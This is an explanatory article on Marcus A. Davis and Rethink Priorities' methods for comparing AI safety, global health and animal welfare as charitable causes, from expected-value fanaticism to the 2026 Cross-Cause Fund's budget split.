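# Marcus A. Davis on weighing AI risk against other causes

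## Davis, Rethink Priorities and the tools for comparing causes, 2018 to 2024

Marcus A. Davis is co-founder and chief executive of Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including risks from artificial intelligence. He argues that nobody has good enough evidence to be confident that any one of these fields is the best use of charitable money, and he favours spreading resources among them. The claim bears on AI safety because many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, rank preventing an AI catastrophe above every other cause. Davis (2025) set out this view at length in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, and in May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) opened a fund that divides donations among the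 same fields.

*Cause areas* are broad fields of charitable work. The three here are global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. Global catastrophic risks are threats that could kill a large share of humanity or cause its extinction, here mainly AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *Cross-cause prioritization* means comparing specific projects or funds from different cause areas on one scale.

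Before he worked on comparing causes, Davis co-founded Charity Science Health, a global poverty charity that launched in 2016, and led cost-effectiveness analyses there. In 2018 he and Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) started Rethink Priorities. In *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, they named vaccination and corporate campaigns for farm animals as its first topics. Davis later helped choose grants for the Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations for animal charities. In *Q&A with Marcus Davis* (2020), he explained that the organization had studied nuclear weapons before AI because he and Wildeford liked quantitative work and nuclear risk offered more data.

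Davis doubts that AI is the best cause, but the organization he runs, Rethink Priorities, has housed AI work. It sponsored a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and when it made Davis sole chief executive in July 2024, Wildeford moved to AI projects. Davis later wrote, in his collected forum comments, that the institute became independent partly because it needed different operational support, and that Rethink Priorities might still be well placed to incubate new AI groups.

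### Why expected value favours AI safety

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose one project is certain to save a thousand lives, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would stop a trillion future people from living. The second project's expected value is a million lives, a thousand times that of the first, even though it would achieve nothing 999,999 times out of a million. The two projects would have equal expected value if the chance were one in a billion.

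A trillion is a small figure in this literature. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives of a century each, which assumes that humanity travels between solar systems and learns to emulate brains in computers. With that many lives at stake, the gamble beats a thousand certain lives at any chance above one in 10^49. The implication that a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs any certain, ordinary good is called *fanaticism*.

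People who work on AI safety mostly reject this picture of their reasoning. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, answered the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had heard conference-goers defend AI work with arbitrarily small probabilities. Carey borrowed Robert Wiblin's comparison to a volunteer on a US presidential campaign, who has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Nobody dismisses volunteering for that reason. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, added that most people in the field think their chances of affecting the outcome are low but real, like those of an extra malaria researcher. On this view, the one-in-a-million chance in the example is an ordinary risk. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people already insure against risks of that size.

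Davis joined that 2015 exchange in a comment under Carey's post, eight years before his first full statement on the subject. He read Matthews as arguing that researchers had about as much reason to believe in a 10^-15 chance of success as in any other tiny positive number, and that there was some chance AI research would speed up the disaster. The case for acting now, Davis wrote, rested on "a number of assumptions with rather large error bars". The election comparison does not answer this objection, because estimates of a campaigner's influence are based on counts of votes and volunteers, and there was no comparable data for AI safety in 2015.

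### Three ways to be averse to risk

One response to fanaticism is to stop relying on expected value alone. *Risk aversion* gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or to the chance of achieving nothing. Rethink Priorities models three kinds, some of which strengthen the case for work on AI risk while others weaken it.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility shows how. It scores a gamble with a worse outcome *w* and a better outcome *b* that has probability *p* as *w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*). If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the score is plain expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely gains get less weight. When this second version is applied to the difference the donor makes, the worse outcome is zero lives saved and the better one, with a probability of one in a million, is a trillion. The square of one in a million is one in a trillion, so the gamble scores one life and loses to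 the thousand. A donor who wants their own actions to make a difference therefore tends to avoid long shots.

A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes applies the same formula to the state of the whole world. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy that trillion-life future, and the project raises it to 80.0001%. The square of the probability rises by about 1.6 in a million, so the project scores 1.6 million lives, compared with one million under expected value. As long as survival is more likely than not, this caution strengthens the case for work on catastrophic risk.

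The last kind is aversion to unknown probabilities. If estimates of the project's chance of success range from one in a million down to one in a trillion, a donor who leans towards the low end values the project at close to one life and prefers to save the thousand.

So "be more cautious" is no instruction at all until the donor says what the caution is about. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk by a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, reported the same split from the organization's own models: some risk-averse rules favoured existential risk work more firmly than expected value did, and others favoured global health. (Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers.)

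### Worldview diversification

Another response is to divide the money. In a 2016 post, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined a *worldview* as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These include beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Doubt about the moral beliefs is called *normative uncertainty*. *Worldview diversification* means putting substantial resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each of several plausible worldviews.

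The post first gives the case against this policy. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost of saving a year of human life through malaria nets at about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 100 hen-years. Someone who values hen-years and human years equally should then think the campaigns 10,000 times better than the nets. Someone who values humans 100 times as much should still think them 100 times better, and someone who gives hens no weight should see no value in them. The two options would be roughly equal only by coincidence, so one worldview is probably far better than the rest, and a donor who cares only about expected value should back the best guess. Investors diversify because bankruptcy hurts them, but a charity that does no good suffers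 no such extra penalty.

Open Philanthropy diversified anyway, mainly because of diminishing returns. It guessed that in causes such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Putting everything into the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, and an even spread yields 5 + 9 = 14. The post also includes an argument from fairness, that people with different values, bargaining before they knew who would end up rich, would agree that the rich one should fund everybody's top causes up to a point. But Open Philanthropy conceded that the expected-value argument works only when the worldviews are reasonably close. If one is better by orders of magnitude, putting everything into it does the most good even with diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities went on to examine whether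 AI safety is better by orders of magnitude.

### Pricing animals and the future

A donor who wants to compare all three cause areas on one scale has to weigh the welfare of animals, such as hens, against that of humans. *Moral weight* is how much a given amount of an animal's welfare counts relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities began researching invertebrate sentience in 2018, and this work grew into the Moral Weight Project. The researchers use evidence about a species, such as how likely it is to be sentient and how intense its experiences may be, to estimate its *welfare range*, which is how strong its pleasures and pains can get compared with a human's. In the 2020 interview, Davis gave snails roughly a 5% chance of sentience but still thought it irresponsible to boil them alive, since nobody would accept a one-in-20 chance of setting a person on fire.

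Jeff Kaufman, a frequent critic of these estimates, objected that people who study animal minds tend to start out unusually sympathetic to animals, which would push the results up. Davis replied that the same objection would apply to research into foreign aid, whose researchers already care about foreigners. His reply shows that the objection is too broad, but not that the numbers are right. In 2020 Davis had said that he had no clear answer on trade-offs between humans and animals.

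In autumn 2023 Rethink Priorities turned to catastrophic risk with a series of studies called CURVE (Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation). *Causes and uncertainty* introduced the series as a test of the common beliefs that donors should maximize expected value and that doing so puts existential risk above all else.

Laura Duffy tested the second belief without the distant future, counting only the next 120 to 180 years and assuming a population of about today's size. Her main input was how much a billion dollars lowers the risk, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Researchers surveyed in the field typically estimated 0.1 to 10 for an effective project. She also allowed for projects that fail or backfire. In one scenario, a project had a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it did, a 55% chance that the effect was good. If the harms had been as large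 as the benefits, those odds alone would have cut the expected gain to a fiftieth of the gain from success (0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.02), but she assumed smaller harms.

As Clatterbuck summarized the results, malaria nets were roughly as cost-effective as projects that removed less than 1.5 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars. Projects that removed far more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as nets, and even the most favourable, rather implausible assumptions raised this to only about 100 times. With Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, campaigns for cage-free hens did at least as well as existential risk work in every plausible scenario. These figures date from 2023 and depend on what researchers then believed a billion dollars could buy.

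Leaving out the distant future removes most of what draws people to the cause, so Arvo Muñoz Morán modelled that future directly. In each period humanity either goes extinct, with probability *r*, or survives and gains some value *v*. If both numbers stay constant, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is nine centuries' worth of value at a risk of 10% per century and 99 centuries' worth at 1%. This creates a problem for the astronomical argument. Removing this century's risk entirely adds exactly *v*, one century's worth, because the later risks remain. Far larger values need further assumptions. If the present is an unusually dangerous time that gives way to safety, and if value per period grows with the cube of time, the future is 110 million times as valuable as in the constant case. Nobody has observed either condition, and whether AI safety ranks above malaria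 nets can depend on them.

Rethink Priorities combined such quantities in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model of 3 November 2023, with Derek Shiller as lead author. Users of this browser tool enter their own assumptions, such as a project's cost, its chance of working or backfiring, and the length of the future. The tool simulates the outcomes and estimates the good done per dollar in a common unit based on years of healthy life. Clatterbuck reported that, across the CURVE work, existential risk projects ranged from orders of magnitude more cost-effective than other causes to about equal or even worse, depending on inputs that are very hard to assess.

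### Davis's statement of November 2023

Four days after the model, Davis and Wildeford (2023), in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, drew conclusions for the organization itself. (Their colleague Bob Fischer wrote a draft.) They stopped treating expected value as the only tool but kept using it, because every alternative also has a flaw. A donor can round tiny probabilities down to zero, but then a chance of 1 in 100 billion counts for nothing while a very slightly higher one can dominate the decision. Buchak's rule avoids that sharp cutoff but breaks a different axiom, the principle that a mixture of two gambles should rank somewhere between them. Choosing among these flaws depends on competing intuitions.

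They then suggested that a person would have to be more than 90% sure for the choice of rule not to matter. Someone who is 70% confident in expected value, and 70% confident that rounding down is right if expected value is wrong, still has 9% left for something else. They suspected that a good rule of thumb in practice was to "spread our bets across our options".

That last step is the weakest. Oscar Delaney objected in the comments that a gambler who does not know the rules has reason to try many games early on to learn which ones pay, but that the case for spreading is much weaker without a plan to narrow down later. Davis and Wildeford had offered the rule as a suspicion and did not derive it in their post. The rule would follow from Open Philanthropy's diminishing returns, but only for causes of similar value.

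Davis defended the rejection of pure expected value in more detail. Michael St Jules proposed capping the value that any outcome can have, which prevents fanaticism about tiny probabilities. Davis answered that gambles with nearly even odds cause the same problem. Suppose an AI policy has a 50.0001% chance of saving a trillion lives and a 49.9999% chance of causing a trillion deaths. Its expected value is plus two million lives, so anyone maximizing expected value must choose it. Davis thought such situations were common in charity, including existential risk work, where people often cannot tell whether an action helps or harms. He added that he had not fully thought the point through. St Jules replied that aversion to making no difference can simply move the tipping point, for example from 50% to 70%.

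Vasco Grilo doubted that fanaticism arises in practice. Davis answered that people never meet fanatical options because they have already rounded them down to zero without noticing, which he considered the right approach. He also gave a reason for funding global health that bore directly on AI. Malaria nets, unlike any of the existential risk projects in the series, had looked "pretty robustly positive" under the different decision theories. But he listed practical reasons for his organization to work across several causes, such as the hundreds of millions of dollars in global health that research might redirect, so its allocation of staff is poor evidence of how he ranked the causes.

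### The 2024 tools

Davis and Wildeford had left open how to turn partial belief in several views into one decision. In 2024 Rethink Priorities published two tools for that problem in a series called CRAFT.

The Portfolio Builder divides a budget among cause areas according to how cost-effective the user thinks each one is, how fast returns diminish and how the user feels about risk. For example, suppose ten times the money always achieved twice as much, in line with Open Philanthropy's guess, and one of ten causes was five times as good as the others. The best split would give that cause about 53% of the budget and each of the rest about 5%. If it were a thousand times as good, it would get more than 99.9%.

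The Moral Parliament tool deals with moral disagreement. The user gives each worldview seats according to how plausible it seems. Each project on a list gets a rating under each worldview, and the user picks an *aggregation method*, a rule that turns those ratings into one budget. Suppose a worldview focused on future people has 50 seats, one that gives animals high weight has 30, and one that puts people alive today first has 20. If each worldview's priorities get funding in proportion to its seats, the budget splits 50/30/20. If only the worldview with the most seats counts, catastrophic-risk work gets the whole budget.

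*Maximizing expected choiceworthiness* averages a project's scores under each worldview, weighted by the user's belief in that worldview. Suppose an AI project scores a million under the future-focused worldview and zero under the other two, where the top projects score a thousand. The AI project wins if the future-focused worldview has 50 of the 100 seats, and it still wins if that worldview has only one, by 10,000 to at most 990. Choosing this voting rule therefore brings fanaticism back. Neither tool, then, yields a fixed share for catastrophic risk. Davis put his own beliefs through the parliament for the 2025 essay.

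## The 2025 essay: no cause is known to be best

Davis published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 3 July 2025. Rethink Priorities later reprinted it with a note calling it an opinion piece by Davis, so the view is his, not the organization's. He doubts that the evidence shows which cause is best, but he does not deny that one may be.

### Where philosophy enters the ranking

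Davis starts with comparisons he thinks almost anyone can make. Saving 100 lives is better than saving 10, and better than spending the same money to give 100 people an hour of art each. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare, and people who believe in strict moral duties can agree on this, as can people who disagree about animals or future generations.

Choosing between malaria nets and pandemic prevention is harder. It requires a moral theory, a decision theory (a rule for choosing under uncertainty) and a position in population ethics (the ethics of actions that change who will exist). Anyone unsure which moral theory is right also needs a method for aggregating across theories. A donor who puts AI safety first for the sake of trillions of future lives relies on all of these, and uncertainty about each one lowers the chance that the ranking is right. If a ranking needs four independent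 premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

That arithmetic overstates the doubt when several lines of reasoning support the same cause. Someone who ignores the distant future could still put AI safety first if the danger to people alive today is large enough and cheap enough to reduce.

### How weak the evidence is

Two people can agree on every property of a theory and still disagree about whether to accept it. Davis imagines Tim and Susan, who both see that expected value leads to fanaticism. Tim accepts this because the theory is well structured, Susan thinks it is bad enough to look for another theory, and no observation would settle their disagreement.

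His main example is a table from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis on shaping the far future. Beckstead tested five views about the value of creating additional people against twelve thought experiments. The worst view had a clear problem in eight of them. The "unrestricted" view, which puts no special limit on the value of additional happy lives, did best, with one clear problem and two doubtful cases. Davis connects this view with the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any ten billion people with excellent lives, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

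Beckstead took the table as support for the unrestricted view, though he warned that the verdicts were his own and that other cases might have changed the result. Davis objects that every view on the list has some counterintuitive result, so the reader still has to decide how much each flaw matters. He finds it hard to believe that evidence like this could make anyone 90% sure. That seems right, but one problem against eight is still a reason to lean towards the unrestricted view, the one on which preventing extinction matters most.

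Davis imagines that biologists have argued for decades over ten accounts of how life began. They disagree about methods and about what each method shows, decisive evidence will probably never arrive, and their careers depend on defending the theory they started with. Davis thinks an outsider's credence (degree of belief) in any one account should be near 0.1 and certainly not above 0.5. Even a biologist in the field could hardly justify much more than 0.2, although many would claim 0.75. He thinks many of the disputes behind cause rankings are like this, and some are in a worse state because few people have worked on them; he dates the first definite treatment of aggregation methods to about 2000.

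The figure of 0.1 comes from dividing belief equally among ten theories, so it depends on how one counts them. If the question is only whether it matters that future people get to exist, there are two answers, and each gets 0.5. But Davis says in a footnote that even 0.1 could be far too high for the current favourite if twenty or thirty new theories are likely to appear in the next century.

Finally, Davis holds that a compelling philosophical argument for an aggregation method is substantially weaker evidence than a single randomized trial in social science, in which researchers assign a treatment by chance. Effective altruists distrust single trials. Davis had informally asked them how confident they would be that a published trial, designed to detect a large effect and reporting one, had even got the direction of the effect right. Their answers ranged from 10% to 70%. He counts this poll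 as practically no evidence, but people who give such answers should find it awkward to be 90% sure of a theory that rests on thought experiments. In *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*, a shorter version for his newsletter, Davis thought people probably should not be even 75% confident on questions such as whether trillions of barely worthwhile lives are better than ten billion thriving ones.

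The comparison with trials is an analogy and yields no number. Davis admits that it is also a philosophical argument. He answers that he objects to high confidence, especially on questions that few people have studied for long, and not to all such arguments.

### One set of beliefs, three different budgets

Davis used Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament tool to see how much the aggregation method matters. He tried several parliaments. One gave equal credence to every theory in the tool, another left out Nietzscheanism, and another included only consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results. A fourth gave popular theories unequal shares. Each parliament divided money among nine hypothetical projects, three from each cause area.

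He found that, with the same moral beliefs and facts, the choice of method could determine which of the three cause areas received at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it. A little risk aversion also changed the results a great deal, usually in favour of global health and animals.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each number below is the good a fixed sum would do according to one worldview, assuming returns do not diminish.

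| Worldview (credence) | Malaria nets | Hen campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-focused (40%) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Animal-focused (35%) | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Future-focused (25%) | 4 | 5 | 1,000 |

- *My Favorite Theory* follows whichever worldview has the most credence, so nets get everything.
- The *Borda count* gives a project two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last, multiplied by credence. Hens win with 135 points, against 115 for nets and 50 for AI safety.
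- Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives AI safety an average of about 251, against 5.7 for nets and 5.6 for hens, so AI safety gets everything.
- A proportional split gives 40% to nets, 35% to hens and 25% to AI safety.

Davis also ran each parliament with a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. In the consequentialist version, the one he displays, this changed the Borda result substantially and the other methods' results only slightly. The same effect appears in the example above if a pest project is added that the present-focused delegates rank second, behind nets, the animal-focused delegates rank third and the future-focused delegates rank last. First place now earns three points. Nets rise to 215 and hens to 195, so the money moves from hens to nets, although no delegate has changed how they rank the two. In Davis's consequentialist run, at least, the instability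 was mostly a flaw of the Borda count, so it gives less reason to doubt the other methods.

The same disagreement appeared in 2024, when Rethink Priorities introduced the tool with a parliament modelled on a survey of effective altruists. Two thirds of its delegates were utilitarians. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, ranked-choice voting gave all of it to shrimp welfare, and bargaining-based methods spread it most widely. That pattern held even without diminishing returns.

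The projects in the tool are fictional, however, and the staff chose default values for their size partly because the resulting rankings looked intuitive. One project is a fund to raise public awareness of existential threats. When the staff made it ten times larger, it went from doing poorly to being a favourite under both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, a method for finding a compromise among the delegates. Davis's run is therefore good evidence that aggregation methods can disagree greatly, but it is a poor guide to how real money should be divided. A better estimate of what AI safety work achieves could change the budget as much as a change of method does.

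### Trouble inside the favourite method

A donor might escape the disagreement by being confident in one method. The most popular candidate is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill and Ord defend in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) for every case where it can be applied. Its supporters often argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but moral theories may share no such unit.

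Davis likes the method overall, but he argues that even its supporters do not know what it implies. They must put different theories' scores on one scale before averaging them. One proposal is to rescale each theory's set of scores so that every set has the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. In the table above, this reduces the future-focused score of 1,000 to about 2. Malaria nets then come first with 1.17, followed by hens with 1.07 and AI safety with 0.72, so the entire budget moves from AI safety to nets even though the method and beliefs are the same. Davis says supporters must also decide whether to keep, reduce or amplify extreme scores, and he sees no settled way to choose.

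He takes a further problem from a paper by Baker. Suppose a person has 10% credence in contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it. The person also has 0.1% credence in an amplified version, which has the same verdicts but multiplies all the stakes by 100,000. The ordinary version has a weight of 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 in the average, while the amplified one has a weight of 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, a thousand times as much. Contractualism would then outweigh almost any rival with ordinary stakes, unless the rival were amplified too.

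Equalizing the variance removes this problem, because both versions of contractualism end up with the same scores. But it also removes the future-focused claim that far more is at stake in AI safety than anywhere else. Anyone who wants to keep that claim needs a reason to accept its large number and reject the invented ones. One plausible reason is that present-focused and future-focused people may agree on what one life is worth and differ only about whose lives count, which would give them a common unit. Nothing comparable supports the multiplier of 100,000. The amplification problem is therefore serious for anyone who applies the method mechanically, but less serious for someone who can explain where the stakes come from.

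Methods that use only rankings avoid amplification. Bargaining methods raise the question of how hard the delegates should negotiate. In a real parliament, a small party that insists on getting everything may stop a coalition from forming. Davis asks whether delegates for moral theories that would take most or all of the money are more like coalition partners driving a hard bargain, or like terrorists who refuse any deal short of total victory and whom real parliaments often exclude. The delegate for a future-focused theory with astronomical stakes could win large concessions if the others treat it as a hard bargainer, but nothing if they treat it as a terrorist. Davis leaves the question open because the answer depends partly on what a person wants from an aggregation method.

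### "Extinction is obviously bad"

Common sense supports several causes but doesn't settle how much to spend on one at the expense of the others. Some people think they can skip the philosophy and put preventing human extinction first, because everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. Davis agrees that it would be, but he also thinks it is common sense that the life of a poor person abroad matters more than a rich person's suit, and that torturing animals is wrong. To divide money among these causes, a donor has to decide how to weigh animals against people, how to value the future beyond the next 200 years or so, and whether many weak claims can outweigh one strong one.

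The essay prompted a reader survey, the *July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), in which one participant argued that "Children dying is bad" needs no deep philosophy, and that anyone who wants fewer children to die can start comparing causes. This approach works for comparing malaria nets with vaccines, and could even work for comparing nets with AI safety if the only question is how many living children each would save. But it can't account for the welfare of hens, and it leaves out the future generations who make up most of the astronomical case for AI safety.

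Davis allows that strong beliefs about facts could settle a ranking of causes despite moral uncertainty. For example, if all life were certain to end next year whatever anyone did, there would be no long-term future to protect. He thinks people should generally not hold such beliefs, but says his reasons are outside the essay's scope. This is a large omission for AI, since many people who put AI safety first do so because of what they expect the technology to do soon.

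### Can firm convictions be reasonable?

A commenter named Lukas challenged the essay's picture of ethics. He is a moral anti-realist, meaning he does not believe in moral facts independent of what people value, and he considers anti-realism obviously true. He suggested that ethics may resemble choosing a career as well as doing science, because there are facts to learn but a person's own interests legitimately matter too.

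Davis replied that the career comparison leaves too much room for personal preference. He also thought "obviously true" was the kind of claim his essay warned against, since most English-speaking philosophers accept or lean towards moral realism. He was not very confident that Lukas was wrong. He observed that they were trading analogies and that neither had the kind of evidence that settles scientific disputes. He thought bargaining among moral views would be useful in practice, whether it led to the right answer or resolved disputes that have none.

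Lukas agreed that the evidence was brittle. But he argued that if there is nothing firmer in ethics than the appeal of one analogy over another, someone who has thought hard about whether creating happy people matters can prudently settle on an answer. He added that although experts disagree, many are individually confident, so it is odd to defer to them and conclude that confidence is a mistake.

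This is a good reply for a donor deciding what to do with their own money. If it is partly up to each person what to value, weak evidence is no reason to fund values that the person has considered and rejected. The reply gives less support to the claim that AI safety is the best cause for everybody, because other donors need not share the conviction. Even someone with settled values may be unable to rank causes. Another commenter put 100% weight on one form of utilitarianism and still felt less certain than Davis about some questions. The commenter estimated that GiveWell's top charities affect the welfare of tiny soil animals about 87,600 times as much as that of humans. Because those animals' lives seemed about as likely to be good as bad, the commenter could not say whether saving human lives did more good than harm.

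### From doubt to spreading

Davis concludes that nobody should be confident that any one of the three cause areas is the best, whether it is preventing global catastrophes, helping animals or helping the global poor. He still thinks donors can rank charities that do the same work. For example, he considers the Against Malaria Foundation better than United to Beat Malaria at saving lives with nets. He sees this uncertainty about causes as a reason to diversify, but leaves the full case for that to another time.

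The missing step is large. Kaczmarek and colleagues share the common intuition that a budget should be divided in proportion to one's credences. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, though no earlier philosophical account of moral uncertainty supported it. They also give an example in which it goes wrong. Jane is torn equally between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she splits her savings between fertility treatment and contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so she should give everything to nets, even though neither theory ranks them first. Nets, hen campaigns and AI safety mostly do not undo one another, so a split among them is safer than Jane's. Even so, doubt about which theory is right can favour a single compromise cause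 over a spread.

A donor who is also unsure which aggregation method to use still has to choose a way to combine the methods, and the final budget can depend on that choice. Giving equal weight to the four methods in the worked example and averaging their budgets puts 35% into nets, about 34% into hens and about 31% into AI safety, which fits Davis's expectation that no cause would come out far ahead. But averaging the budgets applies the proportional rule to methods instead of worldviews. If the donor instead weighted the methods by how much is at stake under each, AI safety could again get everything.

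The alternative is more research, which Davis also wants. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warn in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people must do the difficult work of deciding how much credence each moral view deserves before they draw practical conclusions from moral uncertainty. But Davis thinks that philosophy moves slowly and that some of these questions may have no answer, so a donor who waits for research could wait for decades. If the danger from AI is near, that delay could be harmful. A donor giving this year has to pick an aggregation method on weak evidence, and Davis has not yet shown that a method that spreads the money is better than one that concentrates it.

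## The 2026 fund: from uncertainty to percentages

In the spring of 2026 Davis argued that donors should put their doubts into an explicit model. He gave an example from his own life in Clearer Thinking's *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026), a podcast interview of 28 March. He and his wife needed a different car after having a baby, and he compared hybrids with electric vehicles in a spreadsheet because he couldn't keep track of the rebates, charger costs and maintenance costs in his head. He thought a foundation that moves millions of dollars should take at least that much trouble.

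The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that people trust a number too readily when it comes from a calculation. He also said that he often dismisses someone's whole spreadsheet after finding one assumption he rejects. Davis agreed that these are real problems. His early project on the cost-effectiveness of developing vaccines had taught him how easy it is to make a mistake. But he asked why anyone would expect intuition to succeed where a sophisticated model fails. He trusts his intuition about whether he will like a film because he has watched so many, but he sees no such reason to trust anyone's intuition about how to combine moral theories.

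The film example also counts against models of moral theories, since nobody can check them against results either. Davis's better argument is that readers of a written model can see its assumptions and test whether changing one changes the answer.

In the 2025 essay, Davis had on the whole favored maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the interview he was "pretty sympathetic" to splitting a budget in proportion to one's belief in each moral view, though he wasn't certain it was right. But he advised that a small donor with $1,000 should mostly ignore the problem of combining moral theories and give the money to GiveWell, whose recommended charities do well on almost every moral view. That advice favors a single good compromise over splitting the money. AI risk hardly came up. When Davis listed what a model should compare, he named malaria nets, cash transfers, chickens on factory farms,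 people in the far future and climate change.

He gave catastrophic risks more attention in a newsletter series he began the same spring. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, he wrote that work on AI or pandemics could have a larger expected impact than malaria nets or animal welfare, if the chosen projects are effective. He also argued that donors who ignore questions about risk, animals or the future still answer them by where they send their money: "Everyone is modeling, even if they think they aren’t." He promised later posts on the mistake of dividing money among causes before comparing projects, the case for modelling, and the recommendations from his organization's model.

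### From eight funds to one budget

On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities opened the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to other funds. The 2025 essay had been Davis's personal opinion, but now the organization itself took much the same position. It was "highly skeptical" that any one cause is clearly superior. It estimated that only 2% of the resources effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects from different causes.

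The model covers eight funds.

| Cause area | Funds |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | GiveWell All Grants Fund; Lead Exposure Action Fund |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund; the Navigation Fund's General Farm Animal Fund and Cage-Free Fund |
| Global catastrophic risks | Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund (AI safety) and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund; Sentinel Bio (pandemics) |

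For each one, the researchers first estimate what an extra dollar achieves, in units such as years of human life or years of animal suffering avoided. These estimates involve a good deal of judgment. Laura Duffy, who had tested existential risk projects for the CURVE series, explained one of them in the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a report on the fund's first payout. For cage-free campaigns, she combined two figures for a charity called The Humane League. An outside evaluator's range was 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar. The charity's own figure was 2, which Duffy multiplied by 6 to 15 because it left out how much the campaigns speed up reform. She then cut the product by 70%, because the next dollar probably achieves less than the average past dollar, and called this cut a rough guess. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Open Philanthropy's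 figure in 2016 had been over 200. Vasco Grilo, whose question had prompted her explanation, replied that the evaluator's figure was also an average and needed a cut too.

The model arranges each fund's estimated effects by six time periods and eight attitudes to risk. The periods run from the first five years to everything after 500 years, and the attitudes from plain expected value to heavy extra weight on avoiding harm. Each of the model's 14 worldviews combines one of these attitudes with a weight for every period, moral weights for animals, and an AI discount, which lowers the score of non-AI work to account for the chance that AI makes it irrelevant. To score a fund under a worldview, the model multiplies the effect in each period by that period's weight, adds up the results and converts the total into years of human life.

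Next the model allocates an assumed $200 million in 100 steps of $2 million. After each step it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because their best opportunities are already funded. Suppose there is only one worldview, a hen fund starts with a score of 10 and loses a point each time it receives money, and a malaria fund stays at 7. The hen fund gets the first three steps, at scores of 10, 9 and 8. The two funds then tie at 7, and the malaria fund gets nearly all the remaining money.

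At launch, the model combined the scores from its 14 worldviews using nine aggregation methods, each of which produced a complete budget. The recommended split is the average of those budgets, weighted by the organization's credence in each method. Davis said in the comments that he chose the methods. Averaging means he doesn't have to declare one method correct, but it is itself a proportional split, the kind of rule he had leaned towards in the interview.

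The split also depends on the size of the assumed budget. Nenadov Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reported that the first payout was more than $700,000, about a third of 1% of $200 million. In the example above, a donor with $700,000 would give all of it to hens. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that each gift forms part of a "megadonor" large enough to use up the best opportunities. This makes sense if the fund grows to that size or if other donors coordinate with it. Otherwise, the fund is spreading its money partly in response to diminishing returns that it is too small to cause.

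Rethink Priorities has changed the model since the launch. Its *Methodology* now describes six aggregation methods instead of nine, as well as a separate adjustment for how AI may raise or lower the value of each fund's work. The assumed budget is still $200 million.

### The split

The launch split dates from 18 May 2026. A commenter named Chris put animal welfare's share at 46%, and Davis replied without disputing the figure. Laing, another commenter, noted that the EA Animal Welfare Fund alone received 13%, which leaves about 33% for the two Navigation funds.

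Another commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement complained that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that "AI risk" got about a third of the fund, twice as much as public health. If animal welfare had 46%, global health had about 18% and "AI risk" about 37%. Those shares leave nothing for pandemics or nuclear weapons, so by "AI risk" the commenter almost certainly meant all the catastrophic-risk funds together. AI safety's own share was therefore smaller than 37%.

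On the fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in how the recommendation divides money among AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons than in the other figures. That division depends on guesses about how much of the total extinction risk comes from each source, and small changes in those guesses can move a lot of money.

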